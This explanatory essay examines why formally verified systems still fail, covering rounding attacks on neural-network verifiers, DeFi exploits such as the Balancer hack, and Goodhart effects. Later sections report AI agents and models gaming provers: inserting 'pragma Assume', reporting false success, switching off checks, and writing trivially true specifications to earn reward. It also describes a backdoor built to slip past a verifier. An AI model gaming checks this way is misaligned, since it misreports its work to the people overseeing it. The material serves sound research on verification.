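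A robustness certificate covers only the transformations its designers thought of. For example, a certificate for uniform brightness changes would not cover the shadow attack, which lightens some regions of an image and darkens others.

### Real numbers in the proof, rounded numbers in the computer

The certificates discussed so far failed to cover some change that mattered to people, but others were false even for the changes they covered. The cause resembles the integer overflow in binary search, in that the proofs used real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the computer works left to right, and as 2,020 if it does the subtraction first.

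Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, meaning one that should either prove that no adversarial example exists within the given distance or produce one. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimisation problem and gives it to a commercial solver, which uses floating-point numbers.

To construct their attack, Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used MIPVerify to find the image within the certified distance of the darkened one that brought the network closest to changing its answer. Finally, they randomly changed that image's pixels by less than a millionth until the real network gave a different label.

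They tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images, running each network on five standard implementations of the same calculation. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest implementation, which also rounds the most, accounted for 32 of the 82. Many of the unsuccessful attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time.

CROWN, an "incomplete" verifier that may return no verdict, resisted this attack. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its estimates are conservative enough to leave some room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could still make it issue false certificates by designing a network for the purpose.

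Their adversarial examples came from images they had darkened, whereas Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered test images. Their method finds the direction of the shortest path to another label, moves the image almost exactly the certified distance that way, and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. Rounding also affects the measured length of the change, so they made a lenient count of successes, using ordinary floating-point arithmetic for the length, and a strict one, using an upper bound on the true length.

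| Target | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Very small network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Ordinary small network, complete verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Smoothed classifier for digits | up to 21.11% | not tested |

All of these rates should be zero, except the smoothed classifier's, which was allowed to reach 0.1% because of chance in sampling. The difference between the two columns suggests that many of the lenient successes came from measuring the length wrongly, so the results for neural networks probably overstate how often the certificates were false.

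Most of these violations also matter little in practice. An image that fools the classifier at a distance 10⁻¹³ below the certified radius is no more dangerous than one 10⁻¹³ above it, which the certificate never covered. But subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not always be enough, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error reached about 1,000.

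Certificates from randomized smoothing can also be wrong by a wide margin. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a simple example with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. Voráček and Hein used the same floating-point weakness to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10.

### A back door the verifier missed

Rounding is most dangerous when the person who supplies the network is the attacker. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around one neuron that adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. Floating-point numbers of that size are 16 apart, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁷. The neuron therefore outputs 1 if the computer adds the 1 last, and 0 if it adds the 1 earlier. The attacker runs the network so that the 1 is added last, but the solvers behind MIPVerify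 evidently used another order.

Zombori and colleagues made this neuron the switch for a back door in a digit classifier. The top-left pixel is black in every image of the test set. If it is slightly brighter, above 0.05, the switch turns on and the network adds 1 to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The switch never turned on in MIPVerify's calculation, so the verifier gave the same result as it had before they added the back door. It reported that an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 could fool the network on 4.38% of the images, but the correct figure was 100%.

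A weight of 10¹⁷ would make an inspector suspicious, so the researchers also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. This still fooled the verifier in most trials.

Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1, so the result doesn't depend on the order of addition. About half the time, this disables the back door permanently. In a network where the back door still worked, the verifier now found it for 98.3% of the images. The classifier's accuracy did not change. Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks of this kind would get past the defence.

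### Sound arithmetic

Jin and colleagues recommend a more general repair, interval arithmetic. The computer replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value, always rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The lower end of the final range is a safe radius. With this change, the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers fell to zero. Voráček and Hein have a sound version of smoothing that runs nearly as fast as the standard one on ordinary image files and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers they tried.

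A robustness proof about an idealised network may not hold for the deployed one if it rounds differently, even when the verifier's own arithmetic is sound. An attacker can design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic and on most machines but swaps its two labels in one computing environment. Every sound verifier that works with the exact network will certify it. The certificate leaves its assumption about the environment unstated, so Jia and Rinard want verifiers to specify which implementations their results apply to.

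They also suggest removing the rounding error altogether by quantising the network, which restricts its values to a coarse grid. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer gets 0.1300004, it can round to 0.13 and be exactly right. This works as long as the grid spacing is more than twice the largest possible error. However, researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust.

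Users can't easily tell which verifiers are sound. Developers compare them in a regular competition, but as *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out, nobody knows the right answers to many of the test problems. If one verifier certifies a network as robust and no other tool finds a counterexample, the result goes unchallenged. The paper's own benchmark contains problems with hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that certifies robustness on any of those problems must be wrong.

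## How do formally verified smart contracts lose money?

Anyone can call a smart contract, and nobody can reverse a payment it makes, so an attacker who finds a mistake may be able to empty the contract in a single transaction. Because mistakes can be so expensive and the programs are short, many developers pay for formal verification. Verified contracts have still lost money because attackers found profitable actions that the proved properties didn't rule out.

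### Two correct contracts and a false price

Many tokens trade through a pool that sets its own price. Take a pool with 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 2,000,000 USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Its specification requires every trade to keep the product of the two reserves constant:

x × y = 1,000 × 2,000,000 = 2,000,000,000

The pool's price for ETH is y / x, or 2,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, a trader who adds 2,000,000 USDC raises the USDC reserve to 4,000,000, so the ETH reserve must fall from 1,000 to 500 and the trader receives 500 ETH. The product of the reserves has not changed, but the price of ETH is now 8,000 USDC.

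Suppose a lending contract accepts ETH as collateral and lends up to 80% of its value. It uses this pool as its price oracle, the source from which it reads the price. The attacker doesn't even need 2,000,000 USDC, because a flash loan provides any available sum without collateral on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. The attacker can therefore do all of this at once:

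1. Take a flash loan of 2,000,000 USDC.
2. Exchange it in the pool for 500 ETH.
3. Deposit the 500 ETH with the lender, which values them at 4,000,000 USDC.
4. Borrow 3,200,000 USDC.
5. Repay the flash loan and keep 1,200,000 USDC.

At the ordinary price, the lender holds collateral worth 1,000,000 USDC against a debt of 3,200,000, so it has lost 2,200,000. The attacker has 1,200,000 of that, and the other 1,000,000 went to the pool, which sold its ETH at twice the ordinary price.

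Both contracts met their specifications. The pool kept the product constant, and the lender lent 80% of the quoted value. But the environment assumptions W falsely stated that the pool's price, which the lender relied on, was close to the market price. That assumption might have been defensible before flash loans, because few attackers have two million dollars to spare, but flash loans let attackers borrow the money.

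A common remedy is to average the price over time. If the pool's price is 8,000 for 12 seconds, the length of one Ethereum block, before other traders bring it back to 2,000, the half-hour average is only 2,040. This relies on other traders reacting quickly, and it gives the lender an outdated price during a real crash.

In *Formal verification*, a 2019 talk about his work at MakerDAO, Lundfall said formal methods were very effective for checking what can happen in one transaction and somewhat effective for checking invariants over many. He thought they were much harder to apply to incentives or to front-running, in which someone sees a pending transaction and gets their own in first. Researchers have since used the proof assistant Lean to machine-check some economic properties of constant-product pools. But a proof about the lender would still need assumptions about its price oracle.

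Flash loans also make ordinary mistakes more expensive. In March 2023 an attacker used them to take about $197 million from Euler, a lending protocol. One of Euler's functions let users donate their deposits to the protocol's reserves without checking that their remaining collateral still covered their debts. The attacker borrowed heavily, donated enough to make the account insolvent, then liquidated it at a discount from a second account. The missing property is simply that no action by a user may leave that user's own account short of collateral. Several firms had audited Euler, but a human review proves nothing about cases the reviewers don't consider. The attacker later returned most of the money.

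### How rounding emptied Balancer's pools

Balancer, an exchange made up of pools, is a clearer example of a system that lost money after a proof. On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from version 2 of Balancer across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The verification company Certora had published a report on the affected type of pool three years earlier.

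These pools trade tokens of similar value, such as ETH and tokens that represent ETH earning interest. Anyone who supplies tokens to a pool receives shares in it, called BPT. In a composable pool, traders can also swap BPT for the other tokens.

The contract counts money in whole numbers of a tiny unit, and it converts some tokens to their underlying value before it calculates a price. Suppose a token is worth 1.05 ETH and a trader asks to take out 19 of these tiny units. They are worth 19.95 units of ETH, but the code rounds this down to 19, so the trader pays about 5% too little. In an ordinary trade of 10¹⁸ units, or one whole token, the error is less than one unit.

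Balancer's developers knew about the rounding. In a comment beside the conversion, which Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reproduces, they wrote that its impact was "expected to be minimal". That was true as long as the pool held far more than a few units, and the attackers made sure that it didn't:

1. They swapped BPT for almost all of the pool's other tokens. Balancer let traders owe BPT temporarily, so they did not need to own any.
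2. In the nearly empty pool, they made tiny swaps and underpaid each time. This lowered the value that the contract calculated for the pool, and with it the price of BPT.
3. They bought BPT at the lower price to settle what they owed, and kept the difference.

If an attacker sold 1,000 BPT at a price of 1 and bought them back at 0.6, the profit would be 400. (These prices are only an illustration.)

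### What the proofs about Balancer covered

Certora's 2022 work combined manual review with its Prover, an automatic tool that checks a contract against written rules. The company lists two properties that it proved:

- The users' BPT balances never add up to more than the total supply of BPT.
- Nobody can create new BPT without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

This specification is weak by Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test, because a pool that let anyone withdraw all its tokens for nothing would create no BPT and so would satisfy both properties. Certora writes that the properties ensured that users' balances "always reflected actual underlying assets", but that doesn't follow from the properties as stated. They limit how BPT is created without restricting how the pool's other tokens can be withdrawn.

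Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022), which summarizes the verification, lists three files that it covered, including the one for the composable pool, the type of contract that was exploited. It doesn't list StableMath, the library that contains the pricing formula. In its account of the hack, Certora acknowledges that replacing StableMath's functions with simpler stand-ins made the proofs easier but could hide small rounding errors that add up. Verifiers have good reason to simplify formulas that multiply many variables together, because automatic provers struggle with them, but in this case they also needed to check the rounding.

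Other reviewers had come close to the flaw:

| Date | Reviewer | What the review covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | A version without this flaw; found similar rounding errors |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | A different kind of pool; reported the same flaw with "undetermined severity" |
| June–September 2022 | Certora | Composable pools, by proof and manual review |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable pools, with StableMath explicitly out of scope |

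The Trail of Bits entries are audits, which included testing but not a proof of the exploited code. OpenZeppelin had also audited Balancer, but Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for the firm, say that it reviewed only versions from before the flaw. In October 2021, Trail of Bits could not determine whether the rounding in the pools it was reviewing was exploitable. It recommended testing the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation.

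Brener and colleagues put the loss at over $120 million, and BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts it at over $125 million, including losses from projects that had copied Balancer's code. BlockSec reports that about $45 million was recovered. *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko on Balancer's forum, accounts for about $28 million in recovered funds. Of this, StakeWise, which issues one of the affected tokens, handled $19.7 million separately, and another $4.1 million came from pools that Balancer and Certora emptied before attackers could reach them.

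### Certora's reply

Certora concedes that its properties "were not strong enough to detect the rounding error". It names two that would have been:

- Swapping one token for another and back again never gives a trader more than they started with.
- No user's action lowers the value of one BPT.

The second would have failed when a swap in a nearly empty pool reduced the pool's value without reducing the number of shares. The Prover checks every possible balance, including very small ones, so nobody would have had to think of emptying the pool first.

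Someone could have written either property without knowing about this attack. Bernardi, Dor and colleagues (2020), in *WIP*, had reported that smart contracts were harder to specify than to verify, and that many of them shared the same invariants. The round-trip property would make sense for almost any exchange. Certora says it routinely proves properties of this kind for other protocols, which makes their absence from the 2022 list harder to explain.

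In the company's defence, few people then considered rounding a serious threat. Trail of Bits recalls that the biggest thefts of 2021 and 2022 mostly involved stolen keys and more familiar programming mistakes. Rounding attacks spread later. One emptied the lending protocol Hundred Finance in 2023, and another exploited the same vulnerability at Sonne Finance in 2024. But Balancer says its contracts are "immutable by design", so developers could not update them as the threat changed. A fix means deploying new pools and asking users to move their money.

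Version 3 of Balancer, which Certora also helped to verify, was not affected by the attack. It specifies the rounding direction for every calculation. The Prover still couldn't handle the full arithmetic, so Certora proved the round-trip property only for a simplified pool and added tests for the rest. Certora says this does not rule out every exploit.

### The equation behind DAI

MakerDAO's stablecoin, DAI, is a token meant to be worth one dollar. People create DAI by borrowing it against collateral, so every DAI should correspond to a debt. Either a borrower owes it or, if the collateral fell short, the system does:

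total DAI = borrowers' debts + unbacked debt

Since at least 2018, MakerDAO's developers had known of an invariant they called the Fundamental Equation of DAI, and they believed it could be proved. *When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, reports that Certora's Prover had found a way to violate it by May 2022, when about $6.5 billion worth of DAI was in circulation.

The earlier proofs had not covered the equation. MakerDAO's *Formal Verification* describes the core contracts as "fully formally verified". The specifications behind that claim, in dapphub's *k-dss*, state when a call to each function succeeds and what it changes, and require the call to fail in all other cases. The proofs are about the compiled code that runs on Ethereum, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But each proof covers a single call, and MakerDAO's page lists system-level invariants separately,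 under a higher-level model. In 2019, Lundfall, who co-wrote the specifications, had called such invariants a bonus that comes after the function proofs and is not that difficult to prove.

The violation takes two calls. To avoid updating every borrower's debt whenever interest accrues, the contract stores a base amount and a rate, and multiplies them to get the debt. With interest of 5% a year, the rate after two years is 1.05², or 1.1025. Someone who then borrows 110.25 DAI adds 100 to the base amount. If nobody else owes anything, the equation can fail like this:

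| Event | Base amount | Rate | Borrowers' debts | Recorded total of DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user borrows | 100 | 1.1025 | 110.25 | 110.25 |
| `fold` lowers the rate to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `init` sets the rate to 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The function `init` sets up a new type of collateral. It checks that the rate is 0, which its developers treated as a sign that nobody had used the type yet. `fold` adjusts the rate and the recorded total together, so the equation still holds after that step. Each function does what its own specification requires, but borrowers end up owing 100 DAI that don't exist.

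Certora's Prover found this by induction. For every function and every starting state, it assumes that the equation holds before a call and checks whether it still holds afterwards. Some of these starting states may be ones the contract can't reach, so the Prover sometimes reports false alarms. Here it reported a state with a base amount above zero and a rate of 0, and MakerDAO's engineers recognised that `fold` could produce it.

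Nobody lost money. Only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusts can call the two functions, and governance could already do much worse damage in other ways. Barry and Kirstein say future deployments on other blockchains will include a fix.

MakerDAO's *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (2019), published the month before the system launched, reported that the core contracts had been verified. It also disclosed two vulnerabilities caused by unwanted interactions between parts of the system. One was between the savings module and the rest of the protocol, and the other was between the emergency shutdown and the auctions.

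### Could cheaper tests have found the same errors?

Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) argues that fuzzing a program usually finds the same bugs as formal verification, with less skill and time. The firm wrote the DAI equation as a test and ran its fuzzer, Echidna, on an ordinary computer. Echidna found a case that violated the equation in less than a minute.

It also found, within minutes, a bug that Certora had discovered in version 3 of the lending protocol Compound. Compound used 16 bits, one per asset, to record which assets a user had deposited as collateral. Some code checked these bits with an 8-bit mask, so it ignored every asset after the eighth. A user whose collateral was all in the tenth asset would appear to have none, and the contract would let someone liquidate the account even though the loan was fully covered.

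These results are less damaging to formal verification than they look. Trail of Bits already knew which properties would fail, because the Prover had found both violations first. MakerDAO had been using fuzzing, but the error in the DAI equation had gone unnoticed for about four years. The experiment better supports another claim by Trail of Bits, that writing good invariants is 80% of the work. Both Trail of Bits and Certora also have a commercial interest, since Trail of Bits had just launched a service for writing invariants and Certora sells the Prover.

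Trail of Bits argues that a proof may not cover the code as written, because verifiers may have to rewrite code before a tool can handle it, replace difficult functions with summaries, or limit the number of times a loop runs. For Ethereum's deposit contract, the company Runtime Verification extracted pseudocode from the implementation and proved the pseudocode correct, not the implementation itself.

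### A design error caught before anyone wrote the code

Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, has an example of an error that a proof caught and another that a proof about a model missed. Both errors concern the blockchain itself, not a smart contract running on it.

Monad saves time by accepting transactions into a block using account balances that are three blocks old. If a sender has spent the money for the fee by the time the transaction runs, processing of the block stops and the chain halts. (Category Labs says a violation of a similar property halted another blockchain, Sui, in May 2026.) Monad's designers therefore reserved 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account for fees, with an exception for some users who want to empty their accounts. A transaction that would dip into the reserve has to fail.

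In Monad's first design, the check covered only the sender's account. But an Ethereum-style account can authorise a contract to act for it. Suppose Alice has done this, and a transaction from Bob causes the contract to move all her money elsewhere. Bob's balance passes the check, but if Monad has already accepted a transaction from Alice, she can no longer pay the fee for it. Category Labs found this error before programmers began the implementation, while trying to prove in Rocq that senders can pay the fee for every accepted transaction. The designers extended the check to every changed account that is not a smart contract. The finished proof took four person-weeks in July 2025.

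That proof was about a model of the design. The C++ code written afterwards contained a different bug, which crashed one node on the test network when a sender could not pay a transaction's fee. A separate feature, merged just before the reserve code, had changed how the program reads balances when it runs transactions in parallel. The change was poorly documented, and the reserve code didn't account for it. The developers fixed the bug long before the main network launched. Category Labs has since proved that the C++ function matches the model, but the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept still has no such proof.

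In June 2026 Category Labs gave the faulty C++ code to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, which did not find the bug in repeated trials. It also missed the bug when asked to sketch a proof from the formal specification. When the company asked it in the same conversation for a counterexample to the specification, it found one.

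## What happens when systems are optimised to satisfy a formal specification?

The attackers who emptied Balancer's pools searched for profitable actions that the proved properties did not forbid. A tool that keeps rewriting a program until a verifier accepts it carries out a similar search, even if no one intends harm. If the specification has a gap, the tool may well produce a program that passes verification but does something the specification should have forbidden.

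*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces this problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal. For a verified system, the specification is the proxy and the requirement is the goal.

### Choosing the fastest program

Suppose a tool has written 1,000 programs and proved that each one meets the incomplete sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order. 990 of them sort correctly and 10 return an empty list. Picking a program at random gives a wrong one 1% of the time, but picking the fastest always does, because returning an empty list takes less work than sorting.

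All 1,000 proofs are valid, and only the method of choosing a program differs. Picking the program whose name comes first alphabetically would leave the risk at about 1%, because a program's name, unlike its speed, is unrelated to the gap in the specification.

The risk also grows with the amount of searching. If a generator produces empty-list programs 1% of the time, and a tool keeps the fastest of k programs, the chance that it keeps a wrong one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

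| Programs tried | Chance that the fastest is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

An engineer who inspected a random 50 of the original 1,000 programs would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. Finding nothing wrong would be fair evidence about a typical program, but almost no evidence about the fastest one.

The empty-list program is also the shortest and the easiest to prove correct, so a tool that abandons difficult proofs will favour it even when nobody has asked for speed.

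### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the effect. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these mechanisms, which apply to proof obligations to different degrees.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Unlike height, a proof obligation is either met or not, so there is no higher score to select for. If a tool selects programs only for passing, 1% of its choices in the sorting example will be wrong, however many programs it tries.

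In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads outside the range where the proxy correlated with the goal. This happens when someone picks the fastest program that satisfies the sorting specification. People find the specification adequate because they have ordinary sorting programs in mind, and the fastest program is not one of those.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because they are more informative, although padding an answer doesn't improve it. Something similar could happen with proofs. A team that spends years on a proof by hand has to think hard about what its software should do, so a finished proof has been a sign of a careful specification. If a tool can finish the proof in an afternoon, the team may skip that thinking.

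In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy. When the proxy is a proof obligation, they must be able to edit the specification, add an assumption or exclude code from the proof. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as too weak for adversarial strategies but predicts that this will change.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of a measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. This result is about numerical measures, so it is only a guide to what happens with formal specifications. But a specification sets no limit on how bad a program can be in the respects it leaves out. For example,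 a program that returns an empty list and deletes the user's files still satisfies a specification that requires only ordered output.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

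J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

so that moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with a higher proxy reward has a lower true value.

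The second proxy is safe only if the robot always or never cleans each room. Suppose instead that it can choose at random, and that it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The true value is 1.5 and the proxy reward is 0.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy reward rises to 0.6 but the true value falls to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a sum weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Randomised policies allow small shifts in these weights in many directions. Unless both rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

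If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) finds that this theorem needs one more condition, that the policies' weights do not all lie on a single line, but describes the omission as minor.

The definition is easier to apply to formal specifications than the theorems are. If a program scores 1 when it meets the specification and 0 when it doesn't, the specification is unhackable exactly when every program that passes is at least as good as every program that fails. The incomplete sorting specification doesn't meet this standard, because the empty-list program passes and a program that sorts every list except one rare one fails, even though almost anybody would prefer the second program.

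Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input excludes a program that always returns an empty list, but a program that takes a century to sort ten numbers would still pass. The theorem about finite lists establishes only that some safe proxy exists, which doesn't help anyone write it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines the same question for a system that plans with a faulty model of its environment. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the goal is right but W is wrong. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends in a more complicated way on how the environment responds to actions. The paper proves by a different method that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the system has a large enough range of policies. It also finds that the conditions guaranteeing a safe proxy on a finite list of policies do not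 guarantee a safe environment model.

These worst-case results prove that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that a search will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative. Experiments are needed to show whether searches find such gaps in practice.

### Rewarding a model for passing the verifier

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs without changing the code. Dafny is a programming language with an automatic verifier. After some training on examples, the models received a reward whenever the verifier accepted their specifications.

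The researchers also measured whether each specification was at least as strong as a reference, meaning that it allowed every input the reference allowed and guaranteed at least as much about the output. In a further experiment, they added a reward for specifications that met this standard.

| Model size | Training | Passed the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
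| 0.5 billion parameters | Reward for passing | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Added reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | Reward for passing | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | Added reward for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The reward for passing nearly tripled the smaller model's pass rate but hardly changed its share of strong specifications. If every strong specification also passed, then before this training about 54% of the passing specifications were strong, and afterwards only 22% were. That is a Goodhart effect, and a weak one in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense, since the overall share of strong specifications did not fall. (The paper says that the share kept decreasing during this training, but the final figures are slightly above the starting ones for every model size.)

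One program searched a grid for a princess, marked "p". The reference specification required the returned position to contain a "p". The model rewarded for passing wrote a specification that required only that each coordinate be at least −1 and less than the size of the grid. Some other specifications were true whatever the program did. One included the statement −1.111 = −1.111, and another ended a condition with "or true".

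The reward for strength clearly helped, although "strong" has a limited meaning here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and no person checked each one.

Yan and colleagues also analysed 115 failures of a model with 3 billion parameters. They classed 60 of them (52.2%) as weak specifications, 51 (44.3%) as specifications Dafny could not verify, and four (3.5%) as trivial. This model had already been trained with the reward for strength, so the figures don't measure how often a model writes trivial specifications when it is rewarded only for passing verification. The weak class also includes some cases where the automatic comparison with the reference failed to parse. The researchers conclude that the remaining problem is mostly the difficulty of writing a strong specification rather than cheating.

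### Specifications that are wrong by mistake

AI agents write bad specifications even when they aren't rewarded for weak ones. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to turn 581 programming-contest problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. They tested each specification on cases it should accept and cases it should reject. Many of these cases came from inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions.

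The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 51.1%. Newer models may do better, but the mistakes are instructive:

- Too weak: one specification should have accepted only pairs of numbers with no common factor, but it also accepted pairs that had one. A verifier could have certified a wrong program.
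- Too strong: Gemini described a set of intervals in such a complicated way that its specification rejected correct answers. A correct program could have failed verification. Claude Opus 4.6 got this one right with a simpler condition.

The weakness probably comes partly from the feedback the agents received. While they worked, they could try their specifications on three sample cases, all of which a good specification should accept, so a specification that accepted everything would have passed all three. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the final evaluation had counted only the cases that a specification should accept.

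The agents' mistakes did not come only from misunderstanding the problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports similar mistakes in a larger project. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada, and the automatic prover GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. One component was FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. Its encoding routine always put two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The routine still met every proof obligation. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct results, exposed the mistake. The routine passed the tests for the smallest version but failed those for the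 larger ones.

According to the paper's table, the proof for FrodoKEM covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflow and reading outside an array. Philipp describes this case as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but it would be more accurate to say the encoding had no specification.

An agent in the same project also put two fields in the wrong order when deriving SSH's encryption keys:

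Standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)

Agent: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session ID)

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data. All the proof obligations passed, and the handshake appeared to work because it does not depend on this formula. The first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH then failed. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have found the mistake, because both copies would have made it and communicated without errors.

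### An agent that silenced the prover

Philipp's project also had a case of exploitation. The agent could not prove some of the obligations for ML-KEM, which libcrux also implements. It inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success, but a human reviewer noticed.

The agent's instructions now forbid using the command to hide weak code. The agent stopped doing so, but then switched SPARK checking off in many places, which excluded that code from the proof altogether. Philipp did not want to ban this outright because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs it. Enforcement therefore still depends on the written instructions and human review.

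One can tell exploitation from honest error here without knowing what, if anything, the agent intended. In the FrodoKEM case, the agent wrote faulty code and the check happened not to cover the fault. In the ML-KEM case, the agent changed what the prover had to check. A better specification or more tests would address the first problem, but not the second if the agent could switch them off too.

The Re:Form experiment needs a different criterion because the model wrote the specifications itself. The evidence of exploitation is statistical. Rewarding the model for passing greatly increased the number of specifications that passed but were not strong.

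### How much does a correct specification help?

The strongest evidence in favour of formal specifications comes from *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026). *SWE-PROOF* started with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects with hidden tests for checking each fix. An automated process then wrote a formal specification for each issue and put it through several checks, including attempts by AI auditors to refute it.

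In one issue, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the wrong bounds. The formal specification requires every point to lie within the bounds and each of the four sides to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program could return an enormous box and still pass.

Claude Opus 4.8 received different kinds of help with the issues:

| What the agent received | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
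|---|---|
| Only the issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification also shows where the fix belongs, but it improved the results by about seven points more than the location alone did.

The hidden tests also missed many differences between the agent's unaided fixes and those of the projects' developers. When an AI auditor wrote new tests to find such differences, the share of issues with a passing fix fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper says that the audit overturned 26.8% of the fixes that had passed, but that figure is a percentage of all 500 issues. The audit overturned nearly 32% of the passing fixes. Some of the overturned fixes may still be acceptable, since two reasonable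 programmers can handle an unusual input differently.

The audit used tests, so it shows that the original tests were incomplete, not that a proof would have caught every error. The evidence for proofs is less direct. When the agent had a correct formal specification and had to verify its work against it, the average success rate fell by only 0.9 points. With a structured English specification, 97.8% of the fixes passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also passed an audit. This comparison favours formal specifications, although the researchers checked the two groups by different methods, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

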